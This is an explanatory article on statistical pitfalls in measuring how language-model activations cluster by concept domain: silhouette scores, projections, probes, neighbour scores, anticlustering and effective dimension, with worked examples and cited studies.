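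Rautenstrauch and Ohler fixed the batch score by using cosine distance and by redefining b as the average distance to all cells in other batches, instead of only those in the nearest batch. Their version, the batch-removal-adapted silhouette (BRAS), ranked all the real and simulated gene data correctly. So did CiLISI, an alternative that measures how well batches mix among each cell's neighbours of the same type.

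For cell types, they recommend dropping the silhouette and instead running a clustering algorithm, then comparing its clusters with the known cell types. The comparison uses the adjusted Rand index or normalized mutual information, which measures how much a cell's cluster reveals about its type. Both measures ranked the datasets as expected. The same approach would work for concept domains, though its results depend on the choice of algorithm and it needs more than six points per domain to be informative.

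### High scores from templates, length and shared words

The dilution formula gives the same result whatever causes the distance between the centres. Suppose a model does not distinguish animals from tools, but the researcher uses prompts such as "We saw the … in the field" for animals and "Please hand me the …" for tools. If this wording moves the centres 20 standard deviations apart, the silhouette for single activations in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.02. Averaging 20 prompts per concept is meant to give cleaner concept vectors, but here it makes the confound more prominent. It raises the silhouette to 0.29 because it reduces the scatter but not the effect of the wording that all prompts in a domain share.

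The permutation baseline doesn't detect this confound. Shuffling the labels mixes up the templates along with the concepts, so the real score is far above the shuffled ones. The test shows that the two sets of activations differ, but not whether the concepts or the templates cause the difference.

The best protection is to use every template with every concept. Sofroniew and colleagues did something similar by having the model write stories on the same 100 topics for all emotions. If the prompts already exist, a researcher can swap concepts between them. If "hammer" in an animal prompt is then grouped with the animals, the template accounts for at least part of the score. The researcher can also score the same points again, grouped by template, much as *LASA* scored activations by language and by meaning.

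Prompt length can have the same effect. If prompts about legal terms are long and those about foods are short, the researcher records activations at a later token position for the legal terms than for the foods. Shared words are harder to avoid. "Contract law", "criminal law" and "civil law" end in the same token, and the activations at that token would be similar even if the model had learned nothing about law.

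Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found evidence that shared vocabulary affects similarity measures. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, they applied four measures of how much languages share their representations to 21 models. All four correlated moderately with the overlap between the languages' tokens (about 0.33 to 0.41). These correlations do not prove that overlap causes the scores, but they are a reason to match domains on shared tokens or to report how many they share.

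Confounds can also affect a careful study with held-out data. Sun and colleagues tested their probes on new conversations, but they assigned the model its persona with the same description as in training. The probes may therefore have detected the description's wording to some extent, as well as the personality it described.

### Scores computed after a projection

Researchers often reduce activations to a few dimensions before computing the silhouette. This can remove the dilution, but it can also create false groups or erase real ones.

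Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is the riskiest method because it uses the labels. It finds directions that place the group centres far apart relative to the scatter within each group. If the dog is at (0, 0), the horse at (4, 1) and the hammer at (1, 3), then −x + 4y is 0 for both animals and 11 for the hammer, which separates the animals from the tool. If the dog and the hammer were labelled as one group, −3x + y would be 0 for both and −11 for the horse.

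When there are more dimensions than points, LDA can shrink each domain to a single point whatever the labels, barring exact coincidences in the data. With 30 concepts from five domains in 4,096 dimensions, for example, it can do this along four directions. The silhouette is then 1, even for random labels. Many implementations include a penalty that prevents complete collapse, but the score is still inflated.

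Biologists found a similar problem in between-group PCA, which finds the principal components of the group averages and projects all the points onto them. In *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019) showed that when there are fewer groups than variables, this method can make groups look distinct even in data with no real groups. The method keeps all the variation between the group averages but only a fraction of the variation within groups.

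The effect is very large in spaces with as many dimensions as a language model's. Take twelve points from one round cloud in 4,096 dimensions and split them at random into two groups of six. The averages of the two groups will be about √(2 × 4,096/6) ≈ 37 standard deviations apart by chance. Along the line through those averages, points in the same group are about 1.1 standard deviations apart on average, so the silhouette is about 0.97. In the full space, the silhouette would be close to zero.

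The remedy is to fit the projection on some of the points and compute the score on others. A direction that separates the training points by chance will not separate new ones. *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots* (Cardini and Polly, 2020) proposed a version of this for between-group PCA. For the permutation baseline, the researcher also has to refit the projection after each shuffle of the labels. Fitting it once to the real labels and shuffling afterwards would make almost any result look significant.

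De Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) followed the held-out approach in *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, which compared a speech model trained on Dutch with an English and a multilingual one. They grouped activations by 37 speech sounds, fitted PCA or LDA on recordings of some speakers, and computed silhouettes on three other speakers. Scores were significantly higher after LDA than after PCA, and the Dutch model's advantage was clearer. Since the speakers were new, LDA must have found directions that generalize. They suggest that the information specific to Dutch may lie in a small part of the space, which is when dilution occurs.

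LDA and PCA gave similar silhouette scores for 50 common words. De Heer Kloots and colleagues think word identity may already be prominent in the activations, leaving little for LDA to improve. But they fitted the word projections on only six recordings per word, about 300 in all, which may have been too little data for LDA to find directions that work for new speakers.

In *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Wang, Lao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on conversations containing expressions such as "uh-huh" and "um". They reduced the activations for these expressions to 100 dimensions with PCA, clustered them, and found higher silhouette scores than before fine-tuning. They computed the scores on all the conversations, including those used for fine-tuning, so the increase may be partly specific to text the models had already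 seen.

PCA does not use labels, so it can't separate random groups the way LDA does, but it can raise or lower the score. In the earlier example with Δ = 10, the line between the two centres is the direction of greatest variance. With enough points to identify it, keeping only the first component raises the silhouette from 0.006 to about 0.89. If the activations also have a standard deviation of 30 in some unrelated direction, such as one that reflects sentence length, that direction becomes the first component, and the same reduction gives a silhouette of about 0.

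In real models, the leading principal components often miss the information of interest. Sun and colleagues got slightly worse results with PCA than with the full activations in all three models. Holmström and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which two components held 98% of the variance in some layers of several models. A probe using only those two components did no better than chance at identifying which of ten languages a token came from, while a probe using the remaining components was right 96% to 99% of the time.

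Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, report a related pattern for concepts such as male versus female or singular versus plural. They studied 27 concept directions in 17 models, using the matrix that converts a model's final activations into scores for each next token. They ranked directions by how much the matrix's rows vary along them, and found that concept directions lay more in the low-variance directions than random ones did. On average, the top-ranked directions had to cover 93% of the variance before they accounted for half of a concept direction's squared length, compared with 76% for a random direction. This gap was close to zero in the two Llama 3.2 models and reversed in one other.

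This is only indirect evidence about PCA on activations, because the principal components of the activations may differ from those of that matrix and, as Acharya and colleagues acknowledge, could show a different structure. The findings on languages and personas are more direct. Together, these findings make it unsafe to conclude from a low silhouette score after PCA that a model does not represent the domains.

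UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, is designed to keep close neighbours close together. It doesn't preserve distances, so the gaps between clusters may be much wider or narrower than in the original space. A silhouette score computed from a UMAP plot depends on settings such as the number of neighbours, and is a poor measure of the activations themselves. Rautenstrauch and Ohler used UMAP to plot their data but calculated their scores from the data before that step.

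### Probes and neighbour scores as checks

A linear probe is a natural check on a low silhouette because it can ignore the directions that cause dilution. It must be tested on held-out data, and the choice of what to hold out matters. Suppose the researcher trains a probe on 15 prompts for each of the 30 concepts and tests it on the other five prompts for each concept. The probe can learn to label activations typical of "bee" as "animal" without detecting anything that animals have in common, so it would do just as well if domains were assigned to concepts at random.

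The random control labels described earlier reveal this if all prompts for a concept get the same label. Li and Subramani used such labels, one for each word form, to test probes on 25 models. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels. In the early layers of models tested in English, linear probes identified the dictionary form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked", with 80% to 100% accuracy, but selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani therefore attribute most of that accuracy to surface cues. For grammatical features such as tense and number, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6.

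A stricter test holds out whole concepts. For example, the probe is trained on dog, horse, eagle, salmon and bee, then tested on snake. This tests for something the concepts in a domain have in common, but 30 concepts give only 30 test cases. Random guessing among five domains would get six right on average, and 11 or more about 3% of the time, so a moderate success rate is weak evidence.

Probes and distance measures can also rank models differently. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) compared variants of a model that processes images and text. Probe accuracy at the point where the model produces its answer correlated at 0.98 with performance on a visual test, while a measure based on cosine similarity correlated at −0.94. Control labels showed that the probes weren't just fitting arbitrary labels. But a probe at another position in the same models correlated at only 0.20, so the result depends on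 the probe's position.

A probe is just as vulnerable as the silhouette to a template that differs between domains. Its accuracy also barely differs between centres 10 standard deviations apart and centres 100 apart, since it is close to 100% in both cases.

Researchers can also use a neighbour-based score, which measures the share of each point's k nearest neighbours that belong to the same domain as the point. This works for stripes, rings and other shapes that the silhouette handles badly, as long as the points are dense enough, because only the closest points count. It is also less sensitive to dilution, because small differences in average distance have a much larger effect on which point is closest. In the example with a silhouette of 0.006, if each domain has 300 points, nearly 90% of nearest neighbours belong to the same domain, compared with 50% by chance.

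Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, found such a difference between local and global grouping in Image GPT, an image model trained without labels. The main clusters in its activations did not match the image categories, but in the middle layers an image's nearest neighbours tended to share its category. A silhouette score could easily fail to reflect this if each category were scattered across several clusters.

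In Holmström and colleagues' comparison, the neighbour-based measure was also the most dependable. It had a correlation of 0.90 with how well training in English carried over to other languages, and it was the only one of the four measures whose correlation held up after controlling for model size, model family and task. They note that the comparison may favour this measure because both it and the transfer of skills depend on languages mixing locally. They also did not test how the results depend on k.

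High dimensions also cause problems for nearest-neighbour analysis, because some points, known as hubs, become neighbours of a large share of the dataset. Powell notes that hubs can make the analysis meaningless. Clustered data were the least affected in Powell's simulations. A researcher can check for hubs by counting how often each point appears as a neighbour.

The chance level also depends on the size of the domains. With 30 concepts in groups of six, five of the other 29 concepts share a given concept's domain, so chance is 17%, not 20%. Among the 600 activation vectors, the nearest neighbours of one from a prompt about bees are likely to come from other prompts about bees. The researcher has to exclude these before counting, or the score will be high even if bees are far from the other animals.

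## Negative silhouettes and anti-clustering

An average silhouette below zero means that points lie, on average, farther from their own domain than from the nearest other one. The number of domains, the choice of prompts and the preprocessing can all produce this anti-clustering, so a researcher has to rule them out before concluding that the model pushes related concepts apart.

### The statistical method of the same name

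Statisticians use "anticlustering" to mean deliberately splitting items into groups that resemble one another. HeiCAD, a data-science centre at the University of Düsseldorf, gives the example of assigning questions to different versions of an exam so that the versions are equally hard. The term goes back at least to a 1986 paper by H. Späth, which *A Fast and Effective Method for Euclidean Anticlustering* (2026) cites.

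Suppose an exam has four questions, with difficulties of 1, 2, 8 and 9, to be split into two versions. A clustering algorithm would separate the easy questions from the hard ones, giving a silhouette of 0.86. Anticlustering would put 1 with 9 and 2 with 8, so that both versions have an average difficulty of 5, giving a silhouette of −0.42. The R package *anticlust* finds such groups by maximizing quantities that clustering algorithms minimize, such as the variance within groups. According to *WHOMP* (2024), this brings the group averages together but tends to leave the groups with different spreads. In the example, one version gets the easiest and hardest questions, and the other gets the two in between.

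When a researcher labels domains in advance, a negative score needs an explanation because the researcher, unlike an exam designer, did not choose the groups to produce one.

### Chance with several domains

With more than two domains, random labels give a negative average silhouette because b is the smallest of several noisy averages and so tends to be lower than a, which is a single average.

Suppose the 30 concepts in the running example have no grouping at all, and the distances between them vary independently with a standard deviation of 10% of their mean. For each concept:

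1. a is the average of five distances, so it has a standard deviation of about 4.5%.
2. The average distance to each of the other domains uses six distances, so it has a standard deviation of about 4.1%.
3. The smallest of four such averages is typically one standard deviation below the mean, so b is about 4% smaller than a.

The expected silhouette is therefore about −0.04. It gets lower as the number of domains grows:

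| Domains of six concepts | Expected silhouette with random labels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.02 |
| 5 | −0.04 |
| 10 | −0.06 |

The silhouette score expected by chance also depends on how much the distances between points vary. In a round cloud in 4,096 dimensions, they vary by only about 1%, so the chance score for five domains is about −0.005, and a score of −0.04 would need another explanation.

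*Think Globally, Group Locally* (2025) uses the silhouette to study puzzles in which the player sorts words into groups. It treats a score of 0 as meaning that words are as dissimilar within groups as between them, and it found scores centred on 0 for both the correct groups and those guessed by language models. But in a puzzle with four groups of four words, random groups would score about −0.04 on average if the distances between words varied by 10%, so a score of 0 could be slightly better than chance.

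The permutation baseline gives the right reference value for any set of points. The shuffles should keep the group sizes the same, since small groups have noisier averages. *The Granularity Axis* (2026), a study of how language models represent social roles, does this with 75 roles, keeping 15 at each of five levels. Its p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + the number of shuffles). A test for anti-clustering should instead count the shuffles that score at least as low as the real labels. Otherwise, a strongly negative score would have a p-value near 1 and look unremarkable.

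*A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) shows that the silhouette expected by chance can be well below zero. It used an algorithm to sort students at an Argentine engineering school into more than a dozen groups based on their records, with a silhouette of 0.318. Across 100 shuffles, the average silhouette was −0.122, so the real grouping scored 0.44 above chance. The p-value of 0.0099, or 1/101, means that no shuffle scored as high as the real grouping.

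Shuffling the labels is a weak test when a clustering algorithm chose the groups, because it chose them to fit the points. *Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder* used a stricter test, running the clustering algorithm on 1,000 artificial datasets drawn from a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real data. Researchers who label their domains without looking at the activations don't need this stricter test.

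The silhouette expected by chance can also be above zero. If the researcher scores the 600 activation vectors and keeps each concept's 20 prompts together when shuffling, each vector always shares its domain with 19 others from the same concept. If these are half as far away as vectors from other concepts, a falls by 8% and the expected silhouette is about +0.04. A score of 0 would then be below chance for the 600 activation vectors, but above chance for the 30 concept vectors from the same model and concepts.

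### Scoring domains in pairs

The bias disappears if the researcher scores two domains at a time, because b then has only one candidate, and with random labels a and b have the same expected value.

In *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) recommend pairwise scoring for a different reason. Their software tests whether a model separates the senses of a word such as "current", which can refer to electricity, a bank account or the ocean. It finds the word in Wikipedia articles on each subject and computes silhouettes at every layer, with the subjects as groups. They argue that in a pooled score, two subjects that are close together lower each other's scores, while a third that is far from both looks unusually distinct.

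Suppose the average distance is 1 within each subject, 1.1 between physics and geography, and 2 between either of them and economics. The pooled silhouette is 0.5 for economics but only 0.09 for physics. Unlike the pooled score, pairwise scoring shows which subjects overlap, giving 0.09 for physics and geography and 0.5 for each of the other two pairs.

Pairwise scores are not comparable with pooled ones, and they still need a baseline. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that their software has no permutation test or confidence intervals, and that it will compute a score from very few occurrences. Twelve concepts can be split into two domains of six in only 462 ways, so the scores are noisy. Five domains make ten pairs, and one of them may look unusual by chance. The researcher can allow for this by comparing the lowest of the ten real scores with the lowest of the ten from each shuffle of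 the domain labels.

Another way to remove the bias is to compare each point with all the other domains together, as Rautenstrauch and Ohler did to solve the nearest-cluster problem. Ecologists have long used a similar statistic called ANOSIM, which compares the ranks of distances between groups with the ranks of distances within them. Like the silhouette score, it runs from −1 to 1, and shuffled labels give an average of 0 for any number of groups. *Ecological patterns in multivariate assemblages* (Chapman and Underwood, 1999) examines how to interpret the negative values that still occur.

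### An attribute that cuts across the domains

Suppose the first coordinate records whether a concept is an animal (0) or a tool (1), and the second whether the prompt is a statement (0) or a question (10). With one prompt of each kind per domain, the animals are at (0, 0) and (0, 10), and the tools are at (1, 0) and (1, 10). The line where the first coordinate is 0.5 separates the domains perfectly.

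The animal at (0, 0) is 10 away from the other animal. Its distances to the two tools are 1 and about 10.05, so their mean, b, is about 5.5 and the silhouette is −0.45. By symmetry, all four points have the same silhouette.

Now suppose there are several identical points at each position:

| Points at each position | Average silhouette |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 |
| 2 | −0.17 |
| 5 | −0.01 |
| 6 | +0.01 |
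| 10 | +0.05 |
| 100 | +0.09 |

The positions are the same in every row, so the sign depends on how many prompts the researcher wrote. The calculation of *a* leaves out the point itself. With one point at each position, an animal's *a* therefore includes no animal with the same kind of prompt, while its *b* still includes a tool with that kind of prompt. With ten points at each position, leaving one out makes little difference.

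Using every template with every concept is still good practice. In the running example, if the researcher uses each of 20 templates once per concept and the activations depend almost entirely on the template, the silhouette is only about −0.01, because each template appears with six concepts in every domain. The silhouette is strongly negative when there are few templates and each appears only once per domain.

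A word's nearest neighbour can belong to a different labelled group even when the word's silhouette is close to zero. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason et al., 2026) showed pictures of written words to image models, including some trained on images without captions. In one of these, DINOv3-H, the nearest word to "germany" was "berlin", with a cosine similarity of 0.87. If a researcher labelled countries and capitals as two domains, Germany's nearest neighbour would be in the wrong one, even though the model shifts from country to capital in a fairly consistent direction. But one close capital has little effect on Germany's average distance to 60 capitals. If all the other words were at cosine distance 1 from Germany, its silhouette would be about −0.01.

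Spelling had a stronger influence. A word that differed by one letter, such as "touch" for "torch", was among DINOv3-H's ten nearest words 61% of the time, and a synonym such as "flashlight" 6% of the time. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore sorted words into four spelling clusters, each with equal numbers of words from every category, and measured grouping by category within each cluster. They compared the results with those from category labels shuffled only among words of similar length.

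In language models, even the position of a sentence can have this effect. In *What do you mean, BERT?*, Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, an older Google model that processes sentences in pairs. BERT adds one vector to every token in the first sentence and a different one to every token in the second, and part of this difference remains in the final layer. They found that this remaining difference disturbs the similarities between words, although it has nothing to do with meaning.

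There are three ways to check for such an attribute:

- **Regroup the points by the attribute.** Grouped by statement or question, the four points score 0.90.
- **Score the domains within one value of the attribute.** *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (2026) does something similar with 28 categories, 17 of them about mental health. Because the divide between those 17 and the others could explain much of the agreement between a model and experts, its main analysis uses the 17 alone. The rank correlation with the experts' structure was still 0.54 for a smaller model and 0.63 for a larger one.
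- **Shuffle labels only among points that share the attribute.** For the four points, this leaves only one alternative grouping, which scores −0.453. The real labels score −0.448, slightly better, though four points are too few to draw a conclusion.

Subtracting the average of each kind of prompt from its points would raise the four points' score from −0.45 to 1. But the same subtraction gives four points of high-dimensional noise a score of about 0.17, because it places the animal and the tool in each pair on opposite sides of zero. The result therefore needs to be compared with scores from shuffling the labels within each kind of prompt.

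### Domains with unequal spread

A diffuse domain has a negative silhouette if another domain forms a tight clump at its centre. In high dimensions, two random points at distance R from the centre are usually almost at right angles as seen from it, so they are about √2 × R apart. Each is only about R from the clump, so the diffuse domain's silhouette is about 1/√2 − 1 = −0.29.

The tight domain scores 0.86 if its points are a tenth as far from the centre as those of the diffuse domain, and its score approaches 1 as it shrinks. The average over two domains of equal size is then positive. But if the running example had one tight domain in the middle of four diffuse ones, all four would score −0.29 and the overall average would be about −0.06. A single unusual domain can thus make most of the others look anti-clustered.

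A diffuse domain can have a negative silhouette score even when its centre differs from the tight domain's. In 4,096 dimensions, if the diffuse domain has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, its points are about 64 from their centre. If the tight domain's centre is 10 away from that centre, a linear boundary separates the two domains almost perfectly, but the diffuse domain still scores −0.28. Its score reaches zero only when the centres are about 64 apart.

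The neighbour-based check also fails here. Every diffuse point is closer to the clump than to other members of its own domain, so its nearest neighbours may all have a different label.

The difference in spread may come from how many prompts the researcher averaged over. If all the scatter comes from the prompts, concept vectors averaged over 100 prompts are ten times closer to their domain's centre than single activation vectors are. Combining emotion vectors averaged over many prompts with tool vectors averaged over few could therefore produce this pattern even in a model that treats both domains alike.

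Shuffling labels does not reveal the problem, because every shuffled domain mixes tight and diffuse points. The shuffled domains therefore have similar spreads, and the real score can fall well outside the range of shuffled scores. A better check is to report each domain's silhouette and the average distance of its points from their centre. Removing the tight domain also helps, because the scores of the other four should then return to chance.

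Ecologists have a formal test, PERMDISP, for differences in spread among groups fixed in advance. PRIMER-e's *Concluding remarks* on the test suggest using it alongside PERMANOVA, which tests for differences between groups more generally. If both tests are significant, the groups differ in spread and may also differ in location.

### Subtracting each domain's own mean

Centring each domain on its own average can change even the Euclidean silhouette, which stays the same when all the points are centred on one shared average. It can also create anti-clustering.

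Suppose each domain has five concept vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another and to those of the other domains. All cosine distances are 1, so the silhouette is 0. Now subtract each domain's mean from its own vectors:

1. The product of any two vectors in a domain changes from 0 to −1/5.
2. The squared length of each vector changes from 1 to 4/5.
3. The cosine between them is therefore −1/4, and the cosine distance is 1.25.
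4. Vectors from different domains are still at right angles, so their distance is still 1.

The silhouette is 1/1.25 − 1 = −0.2. In general, it is −1/n for n concepts per domain, or −0.17 for the six concepts in the running example. Euclidean distance also gives a negative silhouette, −0.11 for five concepts.

The subtraction can also turn a positive score that reflects real clustering into a negative one. If each vector also had a component of length 1 that it shared with the rest of its domain, the cosine silhouette would be 0.5 before the subtraction. Subtracting the domain means would remove that component and lower the score to −0.2.

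This could easily happen by accident. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean over all emotions from each emotion vector, which is reasonable for comparing emotions. But if a researcher did the same with tools, using the mean over all tools, and then combined the two sets, each domain would be centred on its own mean. With 171 emotions, the negative bias would be tiny, but the subtraction would still have removed the difference between the two domains' averages.

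Neuroscientists have encountered a similar problem. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) simulated brain responses to faces and houses that had a correlation of 0.3. Subtracting the mean of the two made the correlation exactly −1, as it must for any two conditions. Because the subtraction creates the negative values, Garrido and colleagues reject some researchers' interpretation of them as opposing patterns of brain activity. They recommend using the original data in most cases.

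A researcher can check activations by calculating the mean of each domain. If every mean is exactly zero, someone has centred the domains separately. The researcher can then go back to the original activations or subtract one shared mean from all of them. In the example with vectors at right angles, subtracting a shared mean makes all the cosines slightly negative, but equally so within and between domains, so the silhouette stays at 0.

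If only the centred vectors are available, the researcher can shuffle the labels and subtract the new domain means after each shuffle. In the example, every shuffle then scores about −0.2, so the real score is not unusual. Without this subtraction, the shuffled scores would be much closer to zero and the anti-clustering would look highly significant.

### Labels that do not match the model's grouping

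A model may group concepts by meaning, but in a different way from the researcher. Suppose the concepts bee, honey, salmon and soup have coordinates of 0, 1, 10 and 11. Their average silhouette is −0.45 if they are grouped as animals (bee and salmon) and foods (honey and soup). The average is 0.90 if bee is grouped with honey and salmon with soup.

This is geometrically the same as the example with statements and questions, but the second attribute belongs to the concepts instead of the prompts, so it should persist when the researcher writes new prompts in a different style. If it persists, the score is negative because the labels fit badly, and there is no reason to think that the model spreads related concepts apart.

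BERT provides a real example of mismatched labels. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues treated all occurrences of a word as one group, and found that 25.9% of tokens had a negative silhouette. The average silhouette was 0.06, and in 10% of the groups every token had a negative one. Words with more dictionary definitions had lower scores, as we would expect if the model groups tokens by sense while the labels group them by spelling. This can't be the whole explanation, because many tokens of words with only one meaning also had negative silhouettes.

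It is also unclear what score to expect by chance in that study. With so many words to choose from, the nearest other group may be close by luck, which lowers the score. But the study measured distance to each group's average vector, and if a token is included in its own group's average, that average is closer to it, which raises the score.

A researcher can look for better labels by clustering the activations first and then interpreting the clusters, as Sajjad and colleagues did. They tried to choose the number of clusters with the silhouette and another standard method, but neither gave reliable results, so they set it by hand and found that their conclusions did not depend on the exact number. Any new labels need testing on concepts that were not used to find them, because some grouping of 30 points will always fit better than the original one.

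### Evidence for a real tendency to spread apart

A model could in principle place related concepts far apart. Training might favour this if the model often has to choose between close alternatives, such as two legal terms with different consequences. This is speculative, and some evidence is against it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) includes plots in which concept vectors cluster by domain. Gjølbye and colleagues found that nouns and brands group by category even in image models, though only in the largest ones trained without captions.

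Spreading alone can push the score only so far below zero. The average cosine similarity among n vectors can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), because past that point moving some vectors apart brings others closer together. For six concepts, the limit is −0.2, so their average cosine distance is at most 1.2. If concepts from other domains are on average at right angles to them or farther, the average silhouette can't be below −0.17. A lower score means that some concepts are close to members of another domain, which suggests a crossing attribute or mismatched labels.

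A domain reaches this limit only when its vectors, scaled to the same length, add up to zero. Subtracting the domain's own mean from the vectors in the earlier example produces the same arrangement. No measurement on the final vectors could show whether the model or the subtraction spread the concepts out, so a claim that the model did has to rest on activations from before any such subtraction.

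To support a claim of anti-clustering, the silhouette score should be lower than nearly all scores computed with shuffled domain labels, including when labels are shuffled only among concepts with similar prompts, token counts and frequency. It should be negative in pairwise comparisons between domains of similar spread. The result should also hold for new concepts from the same domains, each tested with several prompts. An untrained network with the same architecture should not show the same result, since otherwise the input format or architecture could be the cause, rather than anything the model learned.

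Even then, an attribute the researcher hasn't thought of could be responsible. A more specific prediction would help rule this out. If the model really spreads related concepts apart, the most closely related ones should be farthest apart, so a drill should be farther from a screwdriver, which is more similar to it, than from a file. The researcher can test this by correlating human similarity ratings with cosine similarity, and the correlation should be negative. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues ran this comparison on 2,290 pairs of words, using BERT's average vector for each word, and found a correlation of +0.705. BERT places words with similar meanings close together, even though a quarter of its tokens had negative silhouettes.

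## Effective dimension

Effective dimension summarizes the eigenvalues from PCA, which are the variances along each component, as one number. Del Giudice (2020) defines it as the equivalent number of perpendicular directions with equal variance. It is 1 when all the points lie on a line, and it equals the number of coordinates when the variance is the same in every direction. Between these extremes, it may not be a whole number.

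### Three definitions

Researchers calculate effective dimension in at least three ways. In the table, λ is an eigenvalue and p is its share of the total, λ/Σλ. Example A has eigenvalues 5, 3, 1 and 1. Example B has one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1.

| Version | Calculation | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% count | number of leading components needed to hold 90% of the variance | 3 | 81 |
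| Participation ratio | (Σλ)² / Σλ² | 2.78 | 4.0 |
| Exponential of the entropy | exp(−Σ p ln p) | 3.22 | 20 |
| The same, on singular values | as above, with √λ in place of λ | 3.76 | 89 |

For example A, the eigenvalues add up to 10 and their squares to 36, so the participation ratio is 100/36. Entropy measures how evenly a total is divided. For n equal shares, it is ln n, so its exponential is n. The participation ratio of n equal eigenvalues is also n, while the 90% count is 0.9n, rounded up.

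The versions differ when the eigenvalues are unequal. The participation ratio squares them, so it depends mostly on the largest, and it never exceeds the entropy version. The 90% count can be far higher than either if a long tail of small eigenvalues adds up to a large share of the variance, as in example B. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a number of top components equal to the participation ratio typically explained 70% to 80% of the variance. In example B, the first four components explain only about half.

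The name "effective rank" can refer to different formulas. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, introduced the entropy version under that name and calculated it from the singular values of a data matrix. For centred points, these are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, which raises the result. Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *From Topology to Retrieval*, cite Roy and Vetterli for their effective rank but calculate it from the eigenvalues. For example B, the effective rank would be 89 using singular values and 20 using eigenvalues. Rottach and colleagues also report a "PCA dimension", the number of eigenvalues at least half as large as the largest, which would be 2 for example A and 1 for example B.

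Two papers' effective dimensions are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula and centred the points in the same way. Chun and colleagues subtract each neuron's mean over the inputs, as PCA does, and note that subtracting each input's mean over the neurons generally gives a different value.

### Effective and intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position locally on the surface where the points lie. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single angle specifies each one. Their participation ratio is 2, because they vary equally in two perpendicular directions.

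Language models contain such circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They grouped components that point in similar directions and examined the part of the activations that each group accounts for. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in the part from one group, and the months did the same in the part from another. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use the circles in calculations such as which day comes two days after Monday.

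The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first was an "intensity" direction that set the circle's radius, so the overall shape was closer to a cone. Specifying a position on a cone takes two coordinates, but the cone's participation ratio depends on how much the intensity varies. If the variances along the three components were 4, 1 and 1, the ratio would be 2, the same as for a flat circle.

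The gap between the two measures is much larger for a curve that keeps turning into new directions. If a point's coordinates are the sine and cosine of an angle, of twice the angle, and so on up to 30 times the angle, the participation ratio is 60 and the intrinsic dimension is still 1. The participation ratio can also be lower than the intrinsic dimension. A flat strip with a variance of 100 along its length and 1 across its width has an intrinsic dimension of 2 and a participation ratio of 1.02.

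Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, found signs of a large gap between the intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations and the number of directions they extend in. They treated the activations for a text's tokens as a cloud of points and estimated an intrinsic dimension of roughly 5 to 15 for most well-formed texts. The variance held by the first k components correlated most strongly with intrinsic dimension when k was about 60, which they take to suggest that the cloud extends in about 60 directions overall. This evidence is indirect, because 60 is the value of k at which the correlation peaks, not a count of large eigenvalues.

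Estimators of intrinsic dimension usually rely on near neighbours. A common one, TwoNN, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the number of points within a given radius grows as the radius to the power d, so the median ratio is 2^(1/d). This median is 2 on a line or circle, 1.41 on a flat surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions.

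The two kinds of measure can give very different conclusions about the same data. Rottach and colleagues computed both for 27 text embedding models, which convert documents into vectors for search, on 11 collections of documents. The entropy version of effective dimension correlated at 0.47 with one measure of search quality, compared with 0.08 for TwoNN. The higher correlation may partly reflect the width of the models' vectors, which Rottach and colleagues found was closely related to effective dimension.

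Estimates of intrinsic dimension may also be wrong. Noise scatters points off the surface in all directions, and Chun and colleagues found that it made TwoNN's estimates far too high on artificial data whose true dimension was known. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) use theory and experiments to argue that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of a network's activations.

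In the running example, 30 concepts are too few for any method based on near neighbours. TwoNN could be run on the 600 activation vectors instead, but most near neighbours share a concept, so it would measure how activations vary between prompts for one concept. We would learn little about how the concepts are arranged.

### Bias from too few points

The participation ratio of a sample is usually too low. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for its size:

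1/measured ≈ 1/points + 1/neurons + 1/true

The "true" value is the one that unlimited inputs and neurons would give. The reciprocals add, as they do for electrical resistors in parallel, so the measured value is lower than each of the other three numbers. Suppose the true value for the running example is 100. With 30 concept vectors of 4,096 numbers each, the right-hand side is 1/30 + 1/4,096 + 1/100 ≈ 0.0436, so the measured value is about 23.

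| True value | Measured from 30 points | Measured from 600 independent points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 12 | 19 |
| 100 | 23 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 344 |

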